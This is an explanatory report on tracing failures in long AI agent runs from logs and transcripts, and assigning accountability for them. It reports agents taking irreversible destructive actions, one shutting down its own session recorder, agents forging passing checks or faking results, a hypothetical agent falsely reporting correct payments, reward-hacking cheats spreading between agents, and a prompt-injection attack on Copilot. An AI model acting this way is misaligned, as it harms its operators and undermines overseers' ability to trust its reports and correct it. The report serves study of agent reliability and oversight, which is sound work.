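# Investigating long-run AI agent failures from outside evidence, and using that evidence for accountability

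## Long agent runs, outside observation and accountability: the basic ideas

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task by itself, seeing the result of each action before it chooses the next. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, analyse data and handle payments, and a single task can take hundreds of steps. When a task goes wrong, the cause may have occurred many steps before anyone notices the problem, and the people who have to explain it usually cannot look inside the model. They try to establish what happened and who should be held accountable from outside evidence: the agent's instructions, the text it wrote, the commands it issued, the replies it received and the changes it made.

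### Agents, runs and steps

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) describes an agent as a system that uses tools, runs in a loop to make decisions in sequence, and determines for itself how to accomplish its task. A tool is any outside function that the model can call, such as a web browser or a bank's payment interface. A language model alone only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold, builds the model's prompt, passes its tool calls to the right program, returns the results, and manages what stays in the model's context over a long run. A test of an agent therefore always tests the model and scaffold together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) points out.

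The difference between the two matters when something fails. *Who&When* is a public collection of failed runs by teams of agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) scanned the collection's hand-crafted cases and found that 45% of them ended when the model provider's content filter crashed the run and the scaffold then output a final answer that no agent had produced. Anyone who read only that answer would have wrongly blamed a model for it.

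A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from the first instruction to the finish. Papers often call it a trajectory. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, treat a run as an ordered sequence of steps, and each step as a triple. With *r* for the written reasoning, *a* for the action and *o* for the observation, step number *t* is

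*s*ₜ = (*r*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ)

The observation is whatever the environment returned, such as a file's contents, an error message or a bank's confirmation. It becomes part of what the model reads at the next step, which is how an early error can affect later steps. When Rahman and colleagues had people mark the mistakes in 2,518 runs, the annotators judged only the reasoning and the action, because the environment produces the observation.

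A run's transcript is the stored record of its steps. Dubois and colleagues use the wider word "log" for any record that an AI system generates in use, including timestamps, error codes and counts of the text processed. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that reconstructing exactly what the agent saw at the beginning of a run takes some work, because the task instructions, the scaffold's settings and the model provider's own standing instructions come from different places.

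### An invented purchasing run

Suppose a company gives a purchasing agent 40 supplier invoices and instructs it to check each one against the order and the agreed price, then pay what the company owes. The company licenses the agent's scaffold from a software vendor, which uses another developer's model. No person approves individual payments. The run takes 120 steps, and 39 of the 40 payments are correct.

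The remaining invoice is for 200 pairs of work gloves. The supplier sells them in boxes of ten pairs, at 30 dollars a box, so the company owes 600 dollars. At step 30 the agent opens the price list, which gives the price per box, and four later steps determine the outcome.

| Step | Written reasoning | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | The gloves cost 30 dollars. | Records "30 dollars per unit" in its notes, a unit being one pair | The notes file is saved |
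| 74 | The invoice total is 600 dollars and the expected total is 6,000. The supplier has probably billed a ten per cent deposit. | Approves the full 6,000 dollars | The invoice's status changes to "checked" |
| 96 | The invoice is ready to pay. | Sends 6,000 dollars to the supplier | The bank confirms the transfer |
| 120 | All the invoices are done. | Reports that it has paid all 40 invoices correctly | The task closes |

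The company has overpaid by 5,400 dollars, and nothing in the closing report would lead it to check. A run of this length is not unusual. The 1,140 failed runs in *LongRCA Bench* (2026), a test of how well tools can trace failures to their source, average 156.3 steps.

Step 31 is the first mistake, meaning the earliest step that was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time. Rahman and colleagues insist on judging steps by that evidence to keep out hindsight. The agent had retrieved the words "per box" from the price list one step earlier, so it had what it needed to get the entry right. If the price list had left out the unit, the entry at step 31 could have been a reasonable reading, and the first mistake would be at step 74, where the invoice gave the agent good reason to look again. Agents often miss such chances to catch an error. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 72% of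 95 failed runs contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it.

### What an outsider can observe

Everything in the table is outside evidence, also called black-box evidence, and so are the company's instructions, the bank's ledger and the supplier's next statement. An investigator can read all of it without access to the model's internals, which are its weights (the numbers set by training) and its activations (the intermediate values it computes as it produces each word). AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists four techniques that developers use for oversight: monitoring actions, reading written reasoning, running tests of behaviour, and probing activations. Only probing needs access to the internals, which the developer of a closed model normally keeps to itself.

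The phrase "black box" has two meanings, as Pasquale points out in *The Black Box Society* (2015). It can refer to a recording device in a plane, train or car, or to a system whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose way of turning one into the other is not. Most people know the phrase from air crashes, so they may misunderstand "black-box evidence" about an agent, which uses the second meaning. The model is the black box, and the transcript is the nearest thing to a flight recorder. The second meaning is also the older one, according to Harvard Design Magazine's *black box*. The term arose in the Royal Air Force's Bomber Command during the Second World War, for primitive computers that guided night raids, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener then extended it to any system with inaccessible inner workings. The first device built for use after an accident followed in 1954.

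Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is an intermediate case. Anyone with the full transcript can read it, but people read it to learn what happened inside the model, and it can be wrong about that. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe several ways this happens. A model may reach an answer and then write a plausible justification for it. Its computation may depend on writing the text, even though the words do not describe that computation. The model may also encode information in its choice or order of words that no ordinary reader would notice.

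The model may have reached its decision through the reasoning in its remark about a deposit at step 74, or it may have been going to keep its figure of 6,000 dollars anyway and mentioned a deposit only to explain the difference. An investigator can't tell which from the transcript. The transcript does show that the agent had the printed total in view, wrote an explanation that none of the documents supported, and approved the payment without checking. The investigator can rely on those facts regardless of what actually led to the decision.

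There are two further reasons for caution. Developers are often reluctant to give outsiders the raw reasoning, and Davies and Bearman grant that they have grounds, because competitors could train their own models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. The reasoning is also becoming less informative. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its model GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier ones. AISI's *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which one can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other available evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

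In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) say they expect models to keep getting harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable. They studied how much a model can do without writing its reasoning down and how far it can control what the reasoning shows, though they call both measures imperfect proxies. Models whose basic training made them better at predicting text could do more without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, could increase its control over what the reasoning shows. An explanation of a failure is therefore safer when it rests on actions and their effects, with the written reasoning used as a source of leads.

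### Why a pass or fail is too little

Most tests of agents record only whether a run succeeded. The purchasing run would pass a test that counted payments, because there are 40 of them. It would fail a test that compared each payment with the invoice total, but neither result would point to step 31.

An agent can pass a task and still cause serious damage. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a software project and cleared the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, so weeks of computation were lost, but the agent finished the build and the run counted as solved. Kirgis and colleagues' cases include customer-service agents that refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. An agent's own closing statement is even weaker evidence of success than a pass. In Anthropic's example,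 an agent ends by saying it has booked a flight, but the way to verify this is to check whether the reservation exists in the database.

A fail can also mislead, because the test itself may be faulty. Kirgis and colleagues read the transcripts of 13 models on τ-Bench Airline, a test in which the agent plays an airline's customer-service representative. They found errors in 25 of its 50 tasks, including reference answers that contradicted the airline's written policy, ambiguous instructions, and faults in the database or the grading. After they removed those tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent solved on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the policy that gave the customer a better solution. Even a deserved fail doesn't show how serious the failure was. An agent that fails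 because of a syntax error gets the same zero as one that deletes an entire branch of a company's code.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that a test is meant to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and that a success that depends on a shortcut may not survive a small change of scaffold or setting. This is their answer to people who say that outcomes are what matter. They concede that reading transcripts at scale relies on language models as judges, which make errors of their own, and claim only that the reading yields information that no final score contains. Someone the agent has already harmed wants to know what went wrong, not how the agent will behave elsewhere, and whoever has to prevent a repetition needs to know which step to change.

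### Accountability, and evidence that others can check

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) is the usual source for the modern concept. Following earlier work, it traces the concept's roots to 1085, when William I required England's property holders to give a count of what they owned. Bovens defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, which can be a superior, a court, an audit office, a parliament or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

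Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the possibility of consequences. Some hold that explanation, debate and judgement are enough. Bovens includes consequences in the definition because, without that possibility, an actor merely provides information and commits itself to nothing. A penalty need not follow in any given case, and the forum need not have the power to impose one. Many audit offices, for example, can expose waste but must leave enforcement to parliament. Publishing information is not accountability by itself, since there is no guarantee that any particular body will examine it.

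Bovens defines the actor as an individual or an organisation. The purchasing agent can produce an explanation when prompted, but it cannot owe one or repay 5,400 dollars. The possible actors are the company that let the agent send payments without approval, the vendor that built the scaffold and the developer that trained the model. Before a forum can choose among them, someone has to work out what happened. In a passage that *An Interactionist View of Accountability* takes up, the political scientist Johan Olsen includes this work in the concept of accountability, which he says involves "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility".

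The facts usually come from a party with an interest in them. The company holds the transcript, and the developer may hold the only copy of the raw reasoning. Evidence is verifiable if someone who does not trust its supplier can still check it. Davies and Bearman apply this test to the safety measurements that AI developers might publish, grading each from 1 (an outsider must rely entirely on trust) to 5 (an outsider can fully verify the result).

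Evidence from a single run varies in the same way. The bank's record of the 6,000-dollar transfer is easy to check, because the supplier's account should show the same sum and neither the bank nor the supplier answers to the company. The note from step 31 may exist only in the company's own files. If the company wanted to shift the blame to the supplier, it could delete the words "per box" from the stored copy of the price list, and an outsider with no other evidence would not know. Verifiable accountability means that the actor must explain itself and the forum can check the explanation without taking the actor's word, so the forum can detect this kind of tampering. Even a genuine record can contain false statements, and an unaltered transcript of the purchasing run still ends with a false report.

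An investigation starts before anything fails, with decisions about what to record and how outsiders can check the record. The investigator then finds the failed runs, locates the step where each went wrong, and tests that diagnosis by rerunning the agent from a saved point. The remaining questions are how much access an auditor needs and who must answer for the failure.

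## How failures build up over a long run

A short calculation shows why long runs are fragile. Suppose every step carries a 1% chance of a mistake serious enough to ruin the run, regardless of what happened before. The probability that a run of *N* steps contains no such mistake is

P(clean run) = 0.99ᴺ

which is 36.6% for 100 steps and 13.4% for 200. At this rate an agent would get through the 120 steps of the purchasing run without a serious mistake about 30% of the time.

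Agents sometimes repair their mistakes, which improves the odds. Rahman and colleagues found that agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs where they had made a mistake. If that share applies here, and every clean run succeeds, the success rate at 100 steps is

0.366 + (0.634 × 0.305) ≈ 0.56

and at 200 steps it is about 0.40. In this model, better repair is worth slightly more than better accuracy. Halving the error rate would raise success at 100 steps from 56% to 73%, and doubling the recovery rate would raise it to 75%. At 200 steps the same two changes give 56% and 66%.

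*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reaches a similar result with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated or failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently. If the agent never cleans up, about one run in ten survives 100 steps. If the agent has a 25% chance of cleaning up a contaminated run at each step, about six in ten survive. These percentages are illustrative, not measured.

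These calculations assume that the risk is the same at every step, that one mistake does not make another more likely, and that a run without a mistake succeeds. None of these assumptions holds well for real agents.

### Does the risk stay constant?

Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) makes the best-known case for a constant risk. It looks at how success falls as tasks get longer, measuring length by the time a person would need. It proposes that an agent faces the same risk of failure in every minute of that time, because a longer task has more steps that could each end the attempt. Each agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. It would succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long.

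Ord dropped this view in 2026 and concluded that the risk probably declines as a task goes on. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) argues that the usual data cannot show this either, because it compares short tasks with different, longer ones. Suppose half of all tasks carry a constant failure risk of 2% a minute and the other half 0.2%. The average risk starts at 1.1% a minute. Among 200-minute tasks, the agent fails nearly all the harder ones, so its successes are mostly on easier ones, and the risk estimated from the success curve is about 0.25% a minute, even though the risk never changed within any task.

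To get around this, Zhao gave two open models the same problem at two lengths and compared their accuracy on the opening steps that both versions shared. In all four experiments, doubling the number of steps made the models less accurate on the shared ones. The largest part of the effect came from the longer lists the models had to read. The task was artificial, so the size of the effect in real work is unknown, but an error rate measured on short tasks may be too low for the first steps of a long one.

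### Mistakes come in clusters

The best evidence on how mistakes follow one another comes from a corpus of 2,518 agent runs that Rahman and colleagues published in September 2026. Of these runs, 1,851 are computer-use tasks in a Linux terminal, 565 are repairs to real software projects, and 102 are analyses of biological data. The terminal and software runs average about 30 steps, and the longest have 200. The agents used models from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi families.

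A wrong step counted as a mistake only if it also committed the agent to something and led away from any path to a solution. Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. The first two people's agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where the first one was. The terminal and software runs also have a label for every step. Language models then sorted 6,967 mistakes from those two domains into 78 types.

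The step labels let us test whether mistakes are independent. In the terminal runs, 10.9% of steps are wrong. If mistakes were independent, a run of average length would have no wrong steps about 3% of the time, and even a ten-step run only 32% of the time, but 55% of the runs have none. In the software runs, 4.3% of steps are wrong. Under independence, a run of average length would have no wrong steps 26% of the time, but 54% of the runs have none. Mistakes are concentrated in some of the runs, and a terminal run with any mistake has seven or eight on average.

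One reason is that agents are more likely to make a mistake right after making one. After a correct step, the next step is wrong 3.0% of the time in software engineering and 5.3% in computer use. After a wrong step, the figures are 40.4% and 58.1%, more than ten times as high in both cases. But this doesn't show that the first mistake caused the second. Hard tasks and weak models produce more wrong steps overall, which would raise these ratios even if no mistake led to another. Differences between runs must matter a good deal, because if every run faced the same 5.3% risk after each correct step, only about 18% of average-length terminal runs would have no wrong steps.

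Two studies reviewed in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* come closer to showing that earlier errors cause later ones. In one, Sinha and colleagues gave models the plan and the knowledge they needed, then inserted wrong answers into the record of the models' earlier work. The models became less accurate on later steps. The other study compared repeated runs of the same model on the same task. When one tool call left the usual path, the next was 22.7 percentage points more likely to leave it too. Earlier errors therefore seem to make later ones more likely, though probably by less than a factor of 11 to 14.

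The third assumption, that a run without a mistake succeeds, is also false. In 588 of the failed runs, or 43%, the annotators could find no single first mistake. Rahman and colleagues describe these as failures that build up through several weak decisions, and they exclude them from their findings about what happens after a first mistake. An investigator who assumes that every failed run has one wrong step will sometimes blame a single step for a failure that several steps caused.

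### Noticing a mistake and recovering from it

In runs with a first mistake, the agent fails to solve the task 69.5% of the time, never acknowledges the mistake in its later reasoning 38.5% of the time, and carries on without correcting it 72.6% of the time. All three happen together in 13.7% of these runs. Agents that notice the mistake have usually just received an error message. When nothing is visibly broken, agents catch the mistake in only about one run in seven. Rahman and colleagues call the findings on recovery and detection "directional" because they rest on smaller samples than the rest of the study. The detection figures also depend on language models that judged whether the agents' written reasoning acknowledged the mistake.

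Software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time. Computer-use agents usually noticed their first mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time. Science agents did badly at both noticing mistakes and solving tasks, though few of their runs contained a mistake.

Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference in recovery rates to feedback. Software projects have tests, which can expose errors the agent's own reasoning missed and confirm that a repair worked. Terminal tasks often have nothing comparable. Within each domain, agents that had noticed their mistake recovered at a rate within two percentage points of those that had not, which suggests that noticing a mistake does little by itself to help an agent recover. The feedback explanation is plausible, but nobody varied the feedback while holding the tasks fixed, and errors in terminal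 tasks may simply be harder to fix.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives one reason why noticing an error helps so little. In 31% of its 95 failed runs, an agent or a tool flagged a problem, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the agent changed its plan and its next action but kept the false belief that had caused the error. A language model annotated the runs, and because all of them had failed, they don't measure how often flagging an error prevents failure.

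The purchasing agent gets poor feedback from its environment. Nothing checks whether the price in its notes file should be "30 dollars per unit" or "30 dollars per box", and the bank will confirm any transfer that the account can cover. The one clear warning comes at step 74, when the two totals disagree, and the agent explains it away. A rule in the scaffold that blocked payment whenever the totals differed would have served the same purpose as a failing test does for a software agent.

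### Where failures start and when they show

The most frequent mistakes are mostly consequences of earlier ones. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands and pointless repetitions, make up 45.1% of the mistakes that Rahman and colleagues classified, but only 35% of those are fresh errors. The rest follow from something that went wrong earlier. For errors of reasoning, such as a false assumption about the code, the fresh share is 69%. The contrast is clearest among first mistakes:

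| Kind of mistake | Share of first mistakes | Share of all mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and planning | 46% | 35% |
| Action | 24% | 45% |

As a run goes on, a larger share of the agent's mistakes result from earlier ones. New errors make up 58% of mistakes in the first third of a run and 39% in the last third. Anyone who tried to improve an agent by counting its errors would spend most of their time on invalid commands, even though many of those commands result from a bad plan made several steps earlier.

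Some errors are hard to classify as fresh or inherited. In the purchasing run, the misread price at step 31 is fresh and the payment at step 96 is inherited. Step 74 is less clear, because the wrong note led to the discrepancy the agent faced, but the agent invented the deposit at that step. The two language models that sorted the mistakes also disagreed on some cases. Their kappa was 0.64 on whether a mistake was fresh or inherited but only 0.30 on its exact type, so the broad families are more reliable than the 78 types. Finding the first mistake is harder still, and none of six leading models could do it in more than a third of the terminal or software runs.

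*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,184 failed terminal runs by seven models in three scaffolds. It marks three points in every run: the decisive error, which determined the failure; the point after which the agent never got back on course; and the first visible sign of trouble. The decisive error need not be the first mistake, since the agent may have repaired earlier ones. A language model drafted the labels, and two people checked and finalised each one.

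Half of the failed runs had reached the decisive error by step 7, half were past saving by about step 12, and half had shown a visible sign of failure by about step 16. The visible sign therefore typically came after the run was past saving, although the order differed in some runs. "Past saving" means only that the agent did not recover in that run; a person or a better agent might have rescued it.

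The end of a run often shows no sign of failure either. Rahman and colleagues report that the final step, taken by itself, was correct in about 84% of the failed terminal and software runs.

### Solved runs that did damage

Rahman and colleagues also searched every run for unsafe actions, including the runs that passed. A keyword scan flagged candidates, and a language model then read the whole run to judge each one. The main judge found 65 unsafe actions. None was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent acknowledged no risk. Most involved overwriting files, deleting data or destroying databases.

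Many of these actions came late in long runs, when the agent was short of space or other resources and cleared things away to keep going. One agent deleted the installed packages that its environment depended on. Another shut down the process that was recording its session, and the test still counted its task as solved. An agent that can stop its own recorder can damage the evidence an investigator needs without intending to hide anything.

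Irreversible destructive actions were rare in solved runs. One of two judges found them in 3 of roughly 1,150 such runs, and the other in 14. A rate of about 1% or less may still be too high for an agent with access to a company's only copy of its accounts. The annotators' step labels missed more than half of the 65 unsafe actions, because a step can advance the task and do harm at the same time. Looking for mistaken steps is therefore a poor way to find harmful ones.

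Other agents faked their results by writing placeholder solutions, simulating a finished computation or forging a passing check. They did this most often in open-ended scientific tasks where no automatic test would expose them. A fabricated result produces no error message, so the only clue in the transcript may be that the agent never ran the computation it reports.

### Will stronger models fix this?

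The HORIZON test deliberately varies the length of tasks. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, define length as the fewest actions a perfect agent would need, so an agent's wasted steps do not count towards it. They lengthen tasks either by adding steps that nobody could skip, such as a permission check before a file change, or by joining several separate tasks into one. They collected more than 3,100 runs on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robot arms.

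Success held up for a while and then dropped steeply, at a different task length in each domain. With the robot arms, GPT-5-mini fell from 93% on the shortest tasks to 41%, 26% and finally 7% as tasks got longer, and Claude 4 Sonnet fell from 96% to 4%. The robot figures need some care because the model had to write its whole plan before a simulator carried it out. It couldn't see the result of one movement before choosing the next, so it had no chance to recover from mistakes.

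Wang and colleagues sort failures into seven categories. Four arise as the run unfolds and account for 72.5% of failures: trouble with the environment, misunderstood instructions, bad plans, and building on earlier errors. The other 27.5% come from what the paper treats as limits in the agent's design: running out of memory, ignoring an instruction that is still in view, and false assumptions. A language model assigned the categories, and the check against human judgement covered only 40 failed runs. A run can show several kinds of failure, so the exact split depends on how the model handled the overlaps.

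The paper concludes from these results that larger models alone are unlikely to remove the main causes of failure, and that agents need better planning, checking and memory. That doesn't follow from the split, because the larger group includes misunderstood instructions and bad plans, which one would expect a stronger model to reduce. The success curves cover only GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, and don't compare smaller and larger versions of the same model.

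Newer models do much better on long terminal tasks. The seven models in *Failure as a Process*, which include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, succeeded in 34% of their runs on Terminal-Bench. Rahman and colleagues report 81.8% on version 2.0 of the test for both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which are no longer the newest models. The comparison is rough because the tasks and scaffolds differ, but it counts against any claim that better models make little difference.

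Stronger models will probably push failures out to longer tasks, where an investigator has more steps to search. If an agent's risk of failing is constant per minute, halving that risk doubles the length of task that it completes half the time, but it will still mostly fail on some longer task. People also tend to give better agents longer work. Success rates can also improve without a stronger agent. Rahman and colleagues raised success on Terminal-Bench 2.0 to 90.2% by having a small separate model choose the best of several attempts. Some patterns of failure recur across benchmarks and model families, as Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues found in *TRACE* from about 10,000 runs by seven models, though the models were largely small and older ones.

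### Failures that spread between agents

Agents increasingly work in teams and read one another's output, so a mistake in one run can become the starting point of another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an experiment that inserted faults into the messages between agents in 29,000 executions. Teams that passed work along a chain or down a hierarchy had a success rate of about 3%, compared with 53% for teams with a flat structure, because in a flat team the correct information could still arrive by another route. In 21% of the failures, there was no immediate sign of trouble.

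Bad conduct can spread in the same way. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied agents that cheat on a test by exploiting a flaw in how it grades them. The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents, most of them running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade tailoring the code to the test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could honestly fail the test or report it, or could cheat by writing code to produce the wrong answer that the test expected.

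Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, each agent could open a file showing its teammates' earlier submissions, marked "accepted" or "rejected". Among agents whose file contained an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced most of this first-round cheating to one sentence in the instructions, which stated that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When he gave the sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated.

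Vaid offers two explanations. The "accepted" label may work as permission, and the teammate's code also supplies a method that the agent might not have found. The evidence supports both. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, so the label mattered. But when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the agents that then saw them still cheated, so catching a cheat is of limited use if other agents can still read it.

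Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to see how far a single cheat could spread. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share after three rounds was 12%. Timing made a large difference in a separate experiment with teams. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, while 82% copied one that the system had already accepted.

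Cheating carried over to new work only in some conditions. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a second problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% baseline. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

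Models also differed in how often they cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Newer models did not always cheat less. With no cheat in the file, GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 44% of the time and the much older GPT-4.1 only 9%. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only one kind of task, so the results are weak evidence of how often such an outbreak would start in a real company.

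When an agent copies a cheat from its teammates' file, an investigator has to look beyond that agent's transcript. The transcript shows the forbidden code and, if the record is complete, when the agent opened the file. To find out where the cheating began, the investigator also needs the file as it stood at that moment and the transcripts of the agents that wrote it.

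## Choosing what to record

The wrong note at step 31 of the purchasing run, "30 dollars per unit", has at least three possible explanations. The price list may have left out the unit. The scaffold may have cut the unit off before passing the text to the model. Or the model may have received the words "per box" and misread them. The note looks the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. In the first case the company would correct its price list, in the second the vendor would repair the scaffold, and in the third someone would have to find a better model or check its work. An investigator needs the exact text that the model received at step 31 to tell these cases apart. If nobody stored that text at the time, it may be impossible to recover.

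### Working back from possible causes

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) start from the possible causes of an incident and ask what information would confirm or rule out each one. They define an incident as an event in which the use of an agent directly or indirectly causes harm. Their approach comes from aviation and other safety-critical fields, where investigators trace a chain of causes from an organisation's practices down to an individual's error. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes into three groups.

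- **System factors** are features of the agent that stay the same wherever people use it: its training data and feedback, the training methods, the scaffold, and the system prompt, which is the developer's standing instruction to the model. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to raise alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The users' messages alone would not have revealed the cause.
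- **Contextual factors** belong to a particular use, such as a vague task, a tool that stops responding, or a web page containing hidden instructions.
- **Cognitive errors** are the agent's own visible failures. It may overlook information, misunderstand it, choose badly, or carry out a sound choice incorrectly. The labels describe behaviour and don't assume that the agent has a human-like mind.

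The explanations of step 31 fall into different groups and need different evidence:

| Explanation | Kind of factor | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The price list gave no unit | Contextual | "Per box" is missing from the tool output at step 30 |
| The scaffold cut the unit off | System | "Per box" is in the tool output but not in the model's input at step 31 |
| The model misread the price | Cognitive | "Per box" is in the model's input at step 31 |

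Ezell and colleagues match kinds of information to kinds of cause in a similar way. System prompts, scaffold logs and lists of recent changes help to test for system factors, while user prompts, outside documents and details of the tools help to test for contextual ones. Written reasoning, actions and timestamps bear on both of these and on cognitive errors. The scheme doesn't connect outside documents with cognitive errors, which seems too narrow, because showing that an agent misread "per box" requires evidence that the document contained those words.

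EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025, is an example of an incident with too little evidence. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. The public advisories describe what happened but not why the assistant complied. It may have failed to recognise the instructions as malicious, or recognised them and obeyed anyway. To find out, and to judge whether Microsoft's repair was adequate, investigators would need the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and the history of changes to Copilot's defences.

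### The parts of a complete record

Kirgis and colleagues divide a log into inputs, execution and outputs. For an agent at work in a company, a complete record would include the following:

| When | What to store |
|---|---|
| Before the run | Task instructions, system prompt, model and scaffold versions, settings, tool descriptions, permissions |
| At each step | The full text sent to the model, its written reasoning, the tool call, the tool's complete output, any errors, the time |
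| Between agents | Every message, its sender and recipient, any shared file as it stood when an agent read it, and an identifier that links their logs |
| At the end | The final output, the state of the files and accounts the agent changed, and the grader's input, rubric and decision |

At each step, the scaffold builds the text sent to the model, or assembled context, afresh from the instructions, earlier steps and notes. On a long run it may shorten or drop older material, so the assembled context is worth recording, though it is easy to leave out because it seems to duplicate the rest of the record. By step 74 of the purchasing run, the price list could have disappeared from the context, leaving only the wrong note. The agent would then have had less chance to catch its error than a reader of the whole transcript would suppose.

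A company may request a model by a general name and receive a particular dated version, so the record should include both names. It should also include settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, and the seed, a number that makes a repeated request more likely to give the same answer.

Saving the agent's written reasoning during the run is also important. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that it cannot, in general, be faithfully reconstructed later from the agent's saved state. Solozobov (2026), in *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*, compared sample records in six vendors' formats and found that reasoning was the only gap common to all six. The comparison used one demonstration example per vendor, so it is weak evidence about real deployments.

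A record of permissions shows who or what authorized an agent's actions. In July 2025 an AI coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a production database despite explicit instructions forbidding such changes. Solozobov notes that records of such a case can show that the agent acted but not on whose authority. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) likewise warns that a record of a tool call may not identify the human objective or the delegated authority behind it. A sample log entry in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) fills this gap by linking each tool call to the user's session, the step of the agent's plan, the credential that permitted the call and the version of the policy that allowed it. At step 96 of the purchasing run, an entry like this would show whether the company had deliberately let the agent send 6,000 dollars without approval or had never set a limit.

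Records from several agents are often hard to combine. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system of five agents that each keep a separate log, so anyone tracing a request has to join the logs of every agent it reached. Passing a shared identifier with each message would make this much easier.

The record should include the grader's input and rubric, because the grader can be wrong too, as it was on some τ-Bench Airline tasks. Without this information, an investigator cannot tell whether the run failed or was graded incorrectly.

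### How much a fuller record helps

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, measured the difference on TraceElephant, a collection of 220 failed runs from two multi-agent systems and one software agent. They placed a recorder between the agents and the model to copy every request and response. Experts then marked the component responsible for each failure and the step at which it became inevitable. Chen and colleagues had language models look for both, first with the whole record and then with parts of it removed. Their best method that did not rerun the agents gave these results:

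| Record | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 66% | 30% |
| Without the system's design and settings | 57% | 23% |
| Without each agent's inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 54% | 17% |

The paper calls the rise in step accuracy from 17% to 30% a 76% improvement, but even with the complete record, the method named the wrong step in seven cases out of ten. The inputs mattered more than the design and settings, especially for finding the step. The method also had the correct answer to each task. Without it, step accuracy fell to 26%, which is another reason to keep the grader's reference answer.

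Chen and colleagues also examined the 184 cases in *Who&When*, whose logs contain only what the agents produced. They judged that in at least 21% of the cases, a developer could not reliably attribute the failure from the log.

*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) planted faults in 216 artificial runs, so the origin of each fault was known. In each run, a component chose a valid reference to the wrong record, and nothing looked wrong until a later step updated that record. The misread price at step 31 is a similar mistake. Five recent models found the origin in 34% to 97% of cases when given full records. When given little more than the components, tools, statuses and links between steps, the same models still detected nearly every failure but found the origin at most 0.5% of the time. They almost always identified the step where the damage became visible as the origin.

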